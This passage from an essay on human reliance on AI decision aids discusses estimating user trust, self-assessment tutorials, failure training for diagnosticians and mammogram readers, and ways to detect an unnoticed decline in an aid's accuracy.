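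An aid used outside the laboratory would also have to measure how much its users trust it. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the history of each session, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. None correlated above 0.51 with users' own ratings in new sessions, and all were poor at identifying moments of very high or low trust. The aid would probably have to keep prompting users to rate their trust, which could change how they think about it.

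### Training people about themselves and about failures

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) argue in *Knowing About Knowing* that an illusion of competence can lead users to misjudge when to rely on AI advice. In their experiment, 249 people solved two batches of logical reasoning problems with AI advice, and some received a tutorial.

The tutorial improved people's judgement of their own performance. Among those who had misjudged it, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But in Liu's reanalysis of the cases in which the AI was wrong, the tutorial's estimated effect on final accuracy was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0), so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. Liu's analysis does not cover cases in which the AI's advice was right.

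Better self-knowledge might not help, because a person who learns that she solves 60% of the problems, not the 80% she had thought, still doesn't know which of her answers are wrong. She may then take more advice in general, which helps her when the aid is right and harms her when it is wrong.

In the life-support simulation, students who had practised with an aid that failed once early on checked its diagnoses more and were less likely to follow a later wrong one. The extra checking took time, but it need not have led them to reject correct diagnoses, since they could confirm those by checking.

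The same training might do less for mammogram readers. A student who saw that a diagnosis contradicted the flow readings learned which readings to check next time, but a reader who learns that the aid missed a tumour may be no better at seeing the next one. Trainers could show readers the kinds of cancer that the aid tends to miss, but if the aid got worse, it might make different kinds of errors.

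### A decline that nobody yet knows about

Disclosure and feedback on trust both require someone to know the aid's current accuracy. If accuracy declines, the published figure may mislead users until someone discovers the change. For example, if an aid labelled 90% accurate is now right 70% of the time, the label gives a user who notices several errors a reason to attribute them to bad luck.

The organisation that runs the aid can check for a decline by regularly testing it on cases with known answers. A screening service could take enough known cancers from its archive, so it would not have to wait for thousands of new examinations. Such a test would reveal a fault in the software but not a decline caused by new scanners or a change in the patients, because the archived images would stay the same.

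Warnings, pauses and having users search first can be used before anyone knows that an aid has declined, but they also burden users while the aid is still good. Pauses triggered by high trust have an advantage because users are likely to trust an aid with a long good record, so the pauses would already be in place when its accuracy first dropped.

Giving users with low trust more reasons to accept an aid's answers could do harm if the aid has got worse. In the experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, the AI's underlying accuracy stayed the same, so users with very low trust were often rejecting good advice. After a real decline, low trust may be justified, and the added reasons would encourage users who had correctly noticed the decline to accept the aid's answers anyway.

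If users search first and the system records their initial answers, the organisation can also count how often they disagree with the aid, without waiting to learn the right answers. One person might need about 855 cases to detect a ten-point fall in the aid's accuracy this way, but 20 users would together reach that number after about 43 cases each. The count could still miss errors that users share with the aid.
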